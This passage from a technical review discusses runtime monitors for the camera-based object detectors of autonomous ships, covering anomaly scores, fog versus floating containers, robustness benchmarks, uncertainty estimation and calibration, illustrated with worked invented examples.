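S_j is one quantity in the predicted state, such as the roll rate. The alarm threshold is the average error on normal data plus three standard deviations. A threshold this high favours avoiding false alarms over catching abnormal states, although Isaku and colleagues say it does the reverse. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about one normal state in 700 would trigger an alarm, while mild abnormalities could easily go undetected.

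Isaku and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five vessels: two large cargo ships, two underwater vehicles and a small USV. When they added errors to the position data for two minutes at a time, the AUROC was between 94% and 99.6%, depending on the vessel and the size of the errors. When they made the ocean current stronger, it was at least 99.9%. However, they list the speed of the current among the system's inputs, so the near-perfect result may partly reflect a direct measurement of the change, which a real vessel might not have.

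Unusual rudder movements were harder to detect. One of the cargo ships made zigzag turns, normally at a rudder angle of 30 degrees, and occasional larger angles counted as abnormal. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal states, the system also flagged 35% of the normal ones.

A motion monitor of this kind can warn of a faulty position sensor or a rudder problem, even if the camera image looks normal. It would not warn of the container, because an object 300 metres ahead has no effect on how the vessel moves. If the vessel then turned hard to avoid the container, the monitor might flag the turn as unusual, even though it was correct.

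### Is an unfamiliar scene a sign of error?

Ferreira and colleagues object to the common practice of judging a monitor by how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because an unfamiliar input is not the same as a model error. A ship's camera detector may find every boat in a harbour it has never seen, yet miss a buoy in its home port in good weather, when the familiar scene should not trigger a scene monitor.

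A monitor can identify every unfamiliar image and still miss most of the detector's errors. In an invented example, a detector processes 1,000 images, 100 of them from an unfamiliar harbour. It makes an error in 20 of the unfamiliar images and in 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images is a perfect OOD detector, but it catches only 20 of the 65 errors, and 80 of its 100 alarms are for images without errors.

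Real monitors have shown the same weakness. Ferreira and colleagues cite their own 2021 benchmark, in which most OOD-based monitors for image classifiers produced many false alarms and missed many errors when tested on detecting the classifier's failures. The road results of Hashemi and colleagues suggest the same weakness, at least for mild noise, which harmed the detector but rarely set off the monitor.

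Ferreira and colleagues attribute the problem to monitors whose specifications don't match what the whole system has to achieve. They treat detection as only one part of a monitor. Designers first have to identify the threats the monitor should guard against and turn safety goals into requirements it can check. They also have to decide how the system should react to an alarm, and test whether the monitor makes the system safer without stopping it too often or using more computing power than the system has.

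Safety goals are hard to turn into requirements for a camera. A robot with a laser scanner can meet the goal "do not hit a person" by checking that its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle, but no such rule exists for raw pixels. On a ship, the goal of not hitting a container might become a requirement to report any object of that size while there is still room to turn. A score for how unfamiliar the whole scene is does not directly show whether that requirement is met, because the score can stay low as the container gets closer.

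Monitoring unfamiliarity is still worthwhile. A vessel at sea usually can't tell whether its detector is right, because nobody is there to supply the correct labels, but it can measure whether the scene resembles those in which engineers tested the detector. An alarm then means that the test results may no longer apply, which is useful to know even if the detector is working well. Some unfamiliar inputs also guarantee an error, since a detector with no class for containers can't name one correctly.

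An error detector would also miss some of the situations when a vessel most needs help. For example, the label "boat" is correct for a burning boat, but a monitor that detects unusual scenes could still call an operator.

Ferreira and colleagues also want to keep the distinction between kinds of unfamiliar input. They recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches, but testing it on each relevant threat, because it may work well for one and badly for another. A ship's monitor would therefore need separate results for fog, night, unfamiliar harbours and floating objects. A good average could hide that it responds to fog but never to a floating container.

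## Is the scene strange because of the weather or because of an object?

A high anomaly score shows that an image differs from the training images, but not why. Fog and a floating container can both raise the score, but the vessel should respond to them differently. Fog alone degrades the whole image and presents no obstacle to steer around, so the vessel should slow down. If a container is ahead and the rest of the image is clear, the vessel should steer around it, because slowing from 10 knots to 5 would only delay a collision with a container 300 metres away from about one minute to two.

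*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats condition shifts and novel objects as separate axes, each with its own detector. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the right response can also vary within one axis. Fog and spray are both condition shifts, but a wiper helps only with spray.

An invented example shows how a monitor can confuse the effects of weather with those of an unknown object. The monitor divides a two-million-pixel image into 2,000 patches and gives each an anomaly score between 0 and 1. The whole-image score is the average of the patch scores, and the local score is the highest. The monitor raises an alarm if the whole-image score exceeds 0.15 or the local score exceeds 0.60. On a clear day with only familiar objects, every patch scores 0.10 and the detector's confidence in a familiar boat is 0.90. The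 last column of the table gives this confidence for each case.

| Cause | Patches affected | Whole-image score | Local score | Confidence in the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | All, at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Sun glitter | 300, at 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.50 in the glitter, 0.90 elsewhere |
| Spray on the lens | 100, at 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.30 behind a drop, 0.90 elsewhere |
| Night with shore lights | 1,960 at 0.40, 40 at 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
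| Container | 2, at 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Fog triggers only the whole-image alarm, and the container triggers only the local one. But spray also triggers only the local alarm, while glitter and night lights trigger both. The detector's confidence doesn't help with the container either, because the boat looks the same as usual and the container may get no box or a confident wrong label.

Subtracting the median patch score from the highest one removes some of the confusion. Fog drops to 0 and night lights to 0.40, while the container stays at 0.70, but glitter (0.60) and spray (0.70) still score high. The arrangement of the patches also matters, since glitter scatters high scores over a wide area and a small object concentrates them in one place. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), which uses separate branches for novel objects and changed conditions,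 identifies a related weakness in pooling pixel scores into one number, which treats the pixels as independent and so discards the information in how they are grouped.

### How much do bad conditions harm a detector?

Whether a weather alarm matters depends on how much the weather affects the detector. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 kinds of artificial image damage, called corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Fifteen of them, including fog, snow, blur and noise, came from a benchmark for everyday photographs. The team added rain, drops on the lens, sun glare, blocked views and six mixtures of two corruptions.

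They trained 13 detectors from four families (YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR) on clean images from SeaShips, which shore cameras had recorded. They also trained the five YOLOv8 models on the Singapore Maritime Dataset and on SSAVE, a set of 827 images from Belgian waterways. Their measure is the share of a detector's clean accuracy that remains under a corruption c:

share kept = (1/5) · Σ_s mAP50(s, c) / mAP50(clean)

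Here s is the severity level, and mAP50 is mean average precision, which summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The table shows some of the results for SeaShips.

| Corruption | YOLOv8n (smallest) | YOLOv8x (largest) | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens | 98% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
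| Sun glare | 96% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| Fog | 95% | 98% | 73% | 99% |
| Rain | 78% | 90% | 89% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise, as in low light | 76% | 84% | 57% | 87% |
| Snow | 59% | 75% | 52% | 58% |
| Low contrast | 57% | 70% | 49% | 94% |
| Frost | 54% | 69% | 54% | 64% |
| Frost and fog | 42% | 60% | 24% | 56% |
| Low contrast and drops | 41% | 52% | 26% | 68% |

The detectors kept between 72% and 85% of their accuracy on SeaShips, averaged over all 25 corruptions. The larger models in each family did better, but YOLOv8x processed only 56 images per second on the test hardware, compared with 153 for YOLOv8n.

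The worst results came from combined image problems, which reduced accuracy more than their separate effects suggest. RT-DETR-R50 kept 94% of its accuracy under low contrast and 99% with drops on the lens. If the two effects multiplied, it would have kept about 93% under both, but it kept only 68%. A monitoring system that checks contrast and lens condition separately could therefore rate both as acceptable while the detector performs badly.

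Under artificial fog, YOLOv8n kept 90% of its accuracy on the Singapore images but only 78% on the Belgian ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the Singapore training set already contained foggy images. Finding the limits of a camera detector's operational design domain (ODD) therefore requires testing that particular detector.

There are reasons for some caution about the mild results for fog and glare. The artificial glare is a bright disc with four spikes, placed at the top edge of an object, so it does not reproduce sunlight glittering across the water. The fog effect was made for photographs without distance information, so it may not hide distant ships more than near ones, as real fog does. The dataset sizes imply only about 700 clean test images for SeaShips, 133 for Singapore and 83 for Belgium. An average can also hide poor performance on the objects that matter most,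 since missed detections were especially common among small objects such as fishing boats. The study did not test objects outside the training classes.

### Measuring the conditions directly

A vessel can measure many conditions instead of inferring them from an anomaly score, then compare them with the detector's design domain. For fog, the important quantity is visibility. The share of light t that gets through uniform haze falls with distance d:

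t = exp(−β · d)

β describes how dense the haze is. One common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. In the earlier haze example, 30% of the light got through. If the container was 300 metres away, β is 0.004 per metre and the visibility is about 750 metres. If engineers have tested the detector only down to a visibility of 2 kilometres, the vessel is outside the design domain, whether or not a container is there.

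Estimating visibility from a ship's camera image is difficult. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) describes road methods that rely on the point where the edges of the road appear to meet, but open water has no such point. Other methods learn visibility from labelled images, but few maritime images come with a measured visibility, so these methods generalise poorly at sea. A dedicated visibility sensor would avoid the problem. Radar could also help by measuring the distance to a ship that is just fading from the camera's view.

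The other conditions are easier to measure. The time and the vessel's position and heading determine where the sun is relative to the camera, and so roughly where glitter will appear. The vessel's IMU records roll and pitch, which can blur images and indicate rough water. When the vessel turns, a drop on the lens stays in the same place in the image, while distant objects shift. With the camera from the Finnish sightseeing boat, a 5-degree turn would move a distant object near the centre of the image by about 130 pixels. *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction* examines how a partly blocked camera affects maritime object detection.

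These measurements can also help to interpret the anomaly score. Suppose that harmless test images with a visibility of about 750 metres have an average whole-image score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. At that visibility, fog easily explains a score of 0.52, but not one of 0.70. The remaining difference might come from smoke, an unfamiliar harbour or a large object. This comparison requires enough harmless images from each combination of conditions to know what score to expect. It also covers only conditions that someone thought to measure, so it cannot replace the general anomaly score.

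### Testing a monitor on familiar objects in bad weather

An object monitor should ignore fog but still react to a container. Many benchmarks do not test this, because their normal test images closely resemble the training images. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a stricter test called full-spectrum evaluation, in which familiar objects count as normal even when conditions have changed, as with a familiar boat in fog. Only new kinds of object, such as a container, count as novel, whatever the weather.

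In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested a network trained on handwritten digits, with letters as the novel objects. In the ordinary test, the energy score separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.7%, where guessing would give 50%. They then added digits from two other sources to the normal images, including photographs of house numbers. The AUROC fell to 25.5%, which means that in about three-quarters of random pairs of a digit and a letter, the digit got the higher anomaly score.

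They also tried a score that used only the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer. These numbers describe an image's style, such as its brightness and texture, and contain little information about which object it shows. The score still achieved an AUROC of 99.8% in the ordinary test. A monitor can therefore do almost perfectly on such a benchmark by detecting a change in style, and fog also changes an image's style.

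Their own score, SEM, tries to remove the style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here p(x) is how probable the network's final features are, given the training images, and p(x_n) is how probable the image's style is. A low SEM score means the object is probably new. In an invented example, a boat on a clear day has log p(x) = −10 and log p(x_n) = −4, so SEM is −10 − (−4) = −6. Fog lowers both logs by 5, so SEM stays at −6. A container on a clear day lowers only log p(x), to −16, so SEM drops to −12.

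SEM reached 96.7% on the letters in the full-spectrum test, but on more varied photographs it reached only 75.7% for the harder novel objects, compared with 71.6% for the maximum-probability score. SEM also treats content and style as independent, though at sea the two are often linked. Ice floes, for example, tend to appear in winter light, so subtracting the style could remove some of the evidence that the ice is new.

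Larger tests show a similar problem. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested monitors for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Their full-spectrum test added corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs to the normal images. Most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the harder novel objects. The AUROC of the maximum-probability score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts the classes into broad groups, fell less, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

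More varied training images helped in the full-spectrum test. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, raised the AUROC of the maximum-probability score from 60.8% to 63.1%. It raised the AUROC of SHE, a score that compares an image's features with patterns stored from training, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result for the harder objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety makes a network rely more on features of the object itself. On a ship, this would mean training on images with many kinds of weather and light.

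Adding only weather to the training images may not be enough. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, generated training images that contain both novel objects and changed conditions, and trained a segmentation network to be uncertain only about the objects. They report leading results on benchmarks with both kinds of shift. For a ship, the equivalent would be images of harmless fog, containers in clear weather and containers in fog. If the training set had containers only in clear weather, the network might learn that fog means no unknown object is present.

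Full-spectrum evaluation is therefore a good test for an object monitor, but a ship also needs a monitor for conditions. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that changed conditions count as normal because a classifier should be able to recognise familiar classes despite them. Classifiers often fail to do this. In the OpenOOD tests, the classifier was right on 76.2% of the ordinary images but only 54.4% once the changed ones were included. A monitor that ignored fog would give no warning when fog made the classifier less accurate.

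### Following a candidate over time

Glitter flickers, while a floating object persists and moves consistently. A monitor can use this difference to judge whether a suspicious patch is an object, without identifying what the object is. The water-segmentation network WaSR-T already uses such differences between frames. Žust and Kristan found that using one earlier frame reduced false detections by 30% overall and by 39% within 15 metres of the boat. With five earlier frames, the reduction close to the boat reached 59%.

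Five frames cover only about half a second at the video's frame rate. Following a candidate for longer gives more information, provided the software first corrects for the vessel's own turning, roll and pitch. At 10 knots, the distance to a stationary container drops from 300 to 250 metres in just under ten seconds. With the Finnish camera, its width grows from about 31 to 37 pixels. If the closing speed stays constant, the time left is

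time left = Δt · w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two widths and Δt is the time between them. This gives about 50 seconds, which is close to the true value. If the same camera were 20 metres above the water, the container would also move from about 100 to 120 pixels below the horizon. Both measurements grow by about a fifth, as they should for a solid object that the vessel is approaching. A patch of glitter has no reason to grow in this way, and it stays below the sun as the vessel moves.

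The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the software measured the second width as 36 pixels instead of 37, the time left would rise to about 60 seconds. A tracker should therefore combine many frames, although waiting for more frames delays a real alarm.

Waves are a more serious problem because they can make the container flicker too. A 1.5-metre crest just in front of the container hides it completely from a camera 2 metres above the water. A rule that requires the object to appear in every frame would reject it as glitter. It would be safer for the tracker to keep a candidate for several seconds and check whether it reappears where its earlier motion would put it.

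Other filters can also remove the object that the monitor is supposed to find. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (2026) filters out doubtful detections using rules based on the training labels and on consistency between successive images. These rules could remove many mistakes about familiar objects, but a container may break one because the training data included no containers. On a ship, a detection that breaks a rule should go to the object monitor instead of being discarded.

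A thermal camera provides another comparison, because glitter and shore lights may look much weaker in its image, while a boat with a warm engine stands out. If both cameras show a compact object in the same place, it is less likely to be an effect of the light. But a steel container that has drifted for days may be close to the temperature of the water, so the thermal camera may miss it. In the 2026 night-time competition described earlier, most networks failed to find moving obstacles even with thermal and lidar data.

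### When fog and a container occur together

Telling the two causes apart is hardest when the conditions and the object are both new. *ODOV* (2025) argues that this combination is more common in real scenes than either change alone. At sea, for example, a storm that washes a container overboard also brings rain, spray and high waves.

In the invented table, the container scored 0.70 above the median patch on a clear day. If haze reduced this difference to 30%, the same proportion as the contrast, only 0.21 would remain. That is lower than the 0.40 from harmless night lights, so a threshold high enough to ignore the lights would miss the container in fog. The monitor could use a lower threshold in fog, because haze also reduces the contrast of waves at the same distance. This works only until the container becomes as faint as the camera's noise. In poor visibility, the absence of a local alarm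 is therefore weak evidence that the water is clear.

Waves create a similar problem without reducing contrast. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) notes that water looks very different from one place to another. Engineers therefore have to train an object monitor on many kinds of rough water, or it will raise constant false alarms. But as with water segmentation, a monitor that accepts more kinds of water may also accept a low, dark container. If the highest patch score in harmless images were 0.30 on calm water and 0.85 in a rough sea, a threshold that avoids false alarms in both would have to be above 0.85. The monitor would then miss a container that scores 0.80, even on a calm day.

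Separate thresholds for calm and rough water would restore the alarm on calm days, but not in rough seas. In rough seas, the monitor needs other evidence, such as how the possible object moves over time. Training could also include low objects among waves, because a network trained only on waves without objects learns to ignore waves but doesn't learn to distinguish them from objects.

An average over all test images would hide this weakness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separately measures how far each test image's content and conditions are from those of the training images. It divides each measure into eight levels, which gives 64 groups of images. A maritime test could use a smaller grid, with sea state and visibility on one side and kinds of object on the other. Each combination would need images of the same water with and without the object. A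 monitor that rarely raises false alarms in rough water but also misses most low objects there has become insensitive to both the waves and the objects.

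## Can a detector's stated confidence be trusted at sea?

A vessel detector gives every box a confidence score, so a planner could treat a low score as a warning. This needs no extra monitor, but it works only if low confidence has a clear meaning and if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the boxes with 80% confidence are correct. Ordinary detectors often meet neither condition.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

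A boat two kilometres away may cover too few pixels to be told apart from a buoy. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *CRUDE* (2020) defines as uncertainty in the data themselves that more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data of a certain kind. The floating container causes it even in a sharp image, because the detector was never trained on containers. Adding labelled images of containers to the training data would reduce this uncertainty.

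According to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), epistemic uncertainty in road detectors is related to objects unlike the training samples, while aleatoric uncertainty reflects distance and occlusion. The difference matters on a ship because an object blurred by distance usually becomes clearer as the vessel approaches, while a container unlike the training samples stays unfamiliar at any distance.

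A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between an unclear image and an unfamiliar object. If a detector rates an object 50% boat and 50% buoy, the image may be too blurred to tell them apart, or the object may be neither. In the example at the start, the detector labelled the container a "buoy" with 86% confidence, although the container was completely unfamiliar to it.

Epistemic uncertainty is also less useful when every object is unfamiliar. *Open-Set Semantic Uncertainty Aware Metric-Semantic Graph Matching* (2024) deals with underwater mapping, where every object may lie outside the training data and so have high epistemic uncertainty. Only aleatoric uncertainty can then show which observations are more reliable. A vessel in a very unfamiliar port could have a milder form of this problem.

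### Dropout, ensembles and evidential outputs

One way to separate the two kinds is to make several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. In principle, the software should average over every set of network weights that fits the training data. Mielke, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, calls this full Bayesian treatment impractical or even infeasible for large modern models, so engineers use approximations.

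Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this on board and runs the network T times on each image, with different neurons switched off each time. An ensemble instead uses several networks that engineers have trained separately. Both methods produce a list of class probabilities p_t for each run t, and the same formulas apply:

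average prediction: p̄ = (1/T) · Σ_t p_t

total uncertainty: H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄(k) ln p̄(k)

aleatoric part: (1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t)

epistemic part: H(p̄) − (1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t)

H is again the entropy of the class probabilities. The epistemic part, also called mutual information, is large when each run gives one class a fairly high probability but the runs favor different classes. The table shows two invented cases with the same average prediction.

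| Object | Boat, buoy in half the runs | Boat, buoy in the other half | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant blur | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Container | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The method fails if all the runs give the same wrong answer. If every run labelled the container "buoy" with 86% confidence, the epistemic part would be zero. This can easily happen because all the runs depend on the same training images.

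Ten full runs take about ten times as much computing as one. The largest detector in the corruption tests by Wang and colleagues processed 56 images per second, so ten runs per image would reduce that to between five and six, which is acceptable at 10 knots. A network that processes only 5.5 images per second, as eWaSR does on its small camera, would need almost two seconds per image. If dropout affects only the last layers, the software has to repeat only those, which takes much less computing. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and memory, as well as five runs per image.

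Evidential networks avoid the repetition. They output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes, and the software converts it into probabilities and an overall uncertainty u:

S = Σ_k (e_k + 1), p(k) = (e_k + 1) / S, u = K / S

Suppose the classes are ship, boat and buoy. If the network outputs evidence of 0, 20 and 20 for the distant blur, boat and buoy each get a probability of 49%, and u is only 0.07. If it outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the container, they each get 37.5%, but u is 0.75. One run is then enough to distinguish the blur from the container, provided the network does output little evidence for the container. As with the energy score, this isn't guaranteed, because the network learns how much evidence to output from its training images.

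Detectors add a further difficulty because each run returns its own list of boxes, and the software has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. It usually groups boxes that overlap by more than a set amount. It can then average their class probabilities and measure how far their positions vary. Small objects are hard to group. If one run draws a 30 by 7 pixel box around the container and the next draws it two pixels to the right and two lower, the boxes share only 50% of their combined area, and a rule that required more overlap would treat them as two objects.

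The software also has to account for runs in which the detector draws no box around an object. If the detector boxes the container in only three of ten runs, an average over those three leaves out the seven misses, even though the misses also indicate uncertainty. If it doesn't box the container in any run, the software has no results to average.

### Becktor and the SHIPS images

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, combined dropout with an outlier score. They developed the method for the GreenHopper, a vessel meant to autonomously cross the Limfjord in Aalborg, Denmark. Their earlier detector distinguished only ships and buoys, and the new network assigns a more precise class. The network was tested on classifying objects and did not have to detect them in a full scene.

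The SHIPS dataset has 10,989 training images and 3,036 test images in seven classes: red buoys, green buoys, people or kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailboats with sails up, and sailboats with sails down. Becktor and colleagues compiled it from their own recordings, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, footage of the Limfjord and public image collections. They also tested the method on CIFAR10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images of animals and vehicles.

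During training, the method fits a bell curve to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from the curve's low-probability edges. The network learns to give these outliers a different energy score from the real images. After training, Becktor and colleagues run the network up to ten times, with a 10% chance of each neuron being switched off. Some versions also use logit normalisation, which stops the network from reducing its training loss simply by making all its logits larger.

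The table gives two error rates for each dataset. The first is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of the familiar images through. The second is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

| Network | SHIPS: outliers that pass | SHIPS: familiar images flagged | CIFAR10: outliers that pass | CIFAR10: familiar images flagged |
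|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.7% | 48.6% | 51.7% | 30.8% |
| Outlier training | 32.3% | 44.2% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Outlier training, 5 dropout runs | 31.3% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| Outlier training, 10 dropout runs | 30.6% | 39.4% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| The same with logit normalisation | 76.3% | 62.5% | 11.9% | 12.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of 44.2% on SHIPS is relative. The share of outliers that pass fell by 24 percentage points, from 54.7% to 30.6%. Outlier training accounts for about 22 of these points and dropout for fewer than 2. Dropout helped more with the second error rate, accounting for about half of its 9-point reduction. Accuracy on familiar images fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 97.3%.

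Even the best version for SHIPS would be a weak monitor. When set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar objects, it misses three in ten outliers, and to catch 95% of outliers it has to wrongly flag 39% of familiar objects. The outliers were photographs of textures, house numbers, rooms and other scenes from six general-purpose datasets. A floating container looks more like a boat than a house number does, so it would probably be harder to catch.

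Logit normalisation halved the errors on CIFAR10 but made the method much worse on SHIPS. Becktor and colleagues point out that SHIPS is small and contains far more vessels than buoys or people. Whatever the cause, an engineer who chose a method by its CIFAR10 results would have picked one of the worst for the ferry.

The dropout runs disagreed more about difficult images. On SHIPS, mutual information was about seven times as high for misclassified images of familiar classes as for correctly classified ones, and 4.5 times as high for outliers as for familiar images. Becktor and colleagues use mutual information as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although it counts as epistemic in the formula above. They describe their networks as well calibrated but report no calibration error.

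### Measuring calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, give the usual measure for detectors, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The software sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with its precision, the share of boxes that are correct:

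D-ECE = Σ_m (|D_m| / |D|) · |prec(m) − conf(m)|

|D_m| is the number of detections in bin m and |D| is the total. The table gives an invented example with 200 detections.

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Precision | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
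| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to 0.09, so confidence and precision differ by 9 percentage points on average. The detector is overconfident in every bin.

A low calibration error can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a bin with an average confidence of 0.75 contains equal numbers of boat and buoy detections, and 95% of the boat detections but 55% of the buoy detections are correct. The bin's precision is 75%, so the gap between its average confidence and precision is zero. Popordanoska and colleagues also criticise the use of bins because the result depends on where their borders lie. They propose comparing each detection with others of similar confidence, giving more weight to the closest.

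The result also depends on what counts as a correct box. D-ECE usually requires an overlap of at least half with the true box. A stricter version, the localisation-aware error (LaECE), multiplies the precision by the correct boxes' average overlap with the true ones. If that average were 70% in the top bin, the product would be 0.63 and the gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.32.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses infrared drone images of people to show that overlap is a poor measure for tiny objects. An error of two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically reduces the overlap to 87% for a box of 32 by 96 pixels, but to 30% for one of 4 by 12. Training a detector to lower its confidence for boxes with little overlap raised its calibration error (LaECE), for example from 6.9% to 7.6% where people stood out least from the background. Training with the distance between boxes in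 pixels gave better calibration than training with overlap.

The same applies to a distant container. With the camera from the Finnish sightseeing boat, a two-pixel error at 300 metres is about 40 centimetres, which hardly matters for steering. A calibration test for a ship should therefore score small boxes on position as well as overlap.

### Objects without a box

If the images in the example also showed 100 objects for which the detector drew no box, the table would not change, because these objects have no confidence to put in a bin. A detector can therefore have a calibration error of zero and still miss every container. According to Zhang and Su, *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, identified this neglect of misses as one of the flaws in the usual way of evaluating calibration.

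In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) account for missed objects by treating each one as a prediction of "background" with 100% confidence. They tested Faster R-CNN and DETR, a newer type of detector, on everyday photographs. On a second photo collection with the same ten traffic classes, the calibration error of the most probable class rose from 5.7% to 13.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 3.6% to 6.7% for DETR. The entropy of the predictions did not change noticeably, so it did not reveal the worse calibration.

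Calibration does not always get worse when the data changes. In a simpler test with only giraffes and elephants, it improved slightly on the second collection, probably because each image there had fewer and larger objects.

Huseljic and colleagues then showed the detectors images that contained none of the training classes. The detectors assigned the new objects to "background" with high probability, so a monitor could not use those probabilities to tell that anything was new. This is the most serious problem for a monitor that relies on confidence, because a detector can be confident that the container is background and draw no box around it.

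A planner really needs the probability that the water ahead is empty. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trained a network to estimate this for any region A of an image. The network predicts an intensity λ at each point, which gives the expected number of object centres per unit area. The probability that the region contains no object centre is then

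P(A is empty) = exp(−∫_A λ(ξ) dξ)

If the intensity over a patch of water adds up to 0.02 expected objects, the patch has about a 98% chance of being empty. Multiplying the probabilities of separate pixels works much less well, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. For example, if 1,000 pixels are each 99.9% likely to be water, multiplying gives only a 37% chance that they all are.

Riedlinger and colleagues measured calibration error for predictions that a region is empty, using random regions of 1,000 pixels in the Cityscapes street scenes. The error was 0.3% for their method and 22.5% for a segmentation network of the same type. It was 99.15% for both Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, another common detector, using emptiness probabilities that the team derived from the detectors' outputs. An error that large is only possible if almost all the regions were empty, so a model that gave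 every region a 99% chance of being empty would also have had a very low error. The method's low error therefore does not prove that it can pick out the few regions that contain something.

The method would still have trouble with the container because it learns intensity from labelled objects. Riedlinger and colleagues state that it captures aleatoric uncertainty but needs another method for epistemic uncertainty. Like a vessel detector, it would also learn to ignore containers that appeared unlabelled in its training images.

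### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. It divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose T on labelled images that the network did not train on. *CalArena* (2026) explains that this calibration set is usually much smaller than the training set, so the correction has to be simple to avoid overfitting. In the first example, the container had scores of 0.5 for ship, 1.0 for boat, 4.0 for buoy and 1.5 for background. With T = 2, the confidence in "buoy" drops from 86% to 59%. The label stays the same because, as *SupportCal* (2026) notes, dividing the scores by a positive number does not change their order.

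Temperature scaling takes little computation, and more elaborate methods should have to outperform it. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compared evidential and ordinary classifiers on medical images. On one dataset, the evidential networks had lower calibration error before temperature scaling, at 5.1% to 6.0% compared with 7.7% to 8.5%. After both were scaled, the ordinary networks had lower error, at 2.5% to 3.1% compared with 3.9% to 4.4%.

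Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction. It replaces each confidence with the precision observed at that level, without reversing the order of any two confidences. According to Zhang and Su, Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector trained specifically for good calibration, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on everyday photographs.

Neither method guarantees anything about new conditions. If T comes from images taken on clear summer days, it corrects the detector's average overconfidence on such days, but the same detector may need a much larger T in fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the error can also vary by class, size and image region, and is hard to correct without labels from the new conditions. Nobody supplies those labels on a ship during a voyage.

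Calibration can also improve while the detector gets worse. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on street scenes with artificial fog, in which isotonic regression improved calibration but the boxes still became less accurate. It also describes a test from *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, in which Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) chose a confidence threshold for each class on images like the training data, then applied it to a different road dataset. At these thresholds, most of their Faster R-CNN detector's errors were missed objects. Little can therefore be inferred about the miss rate in one sea area from a threshold chosen in another.

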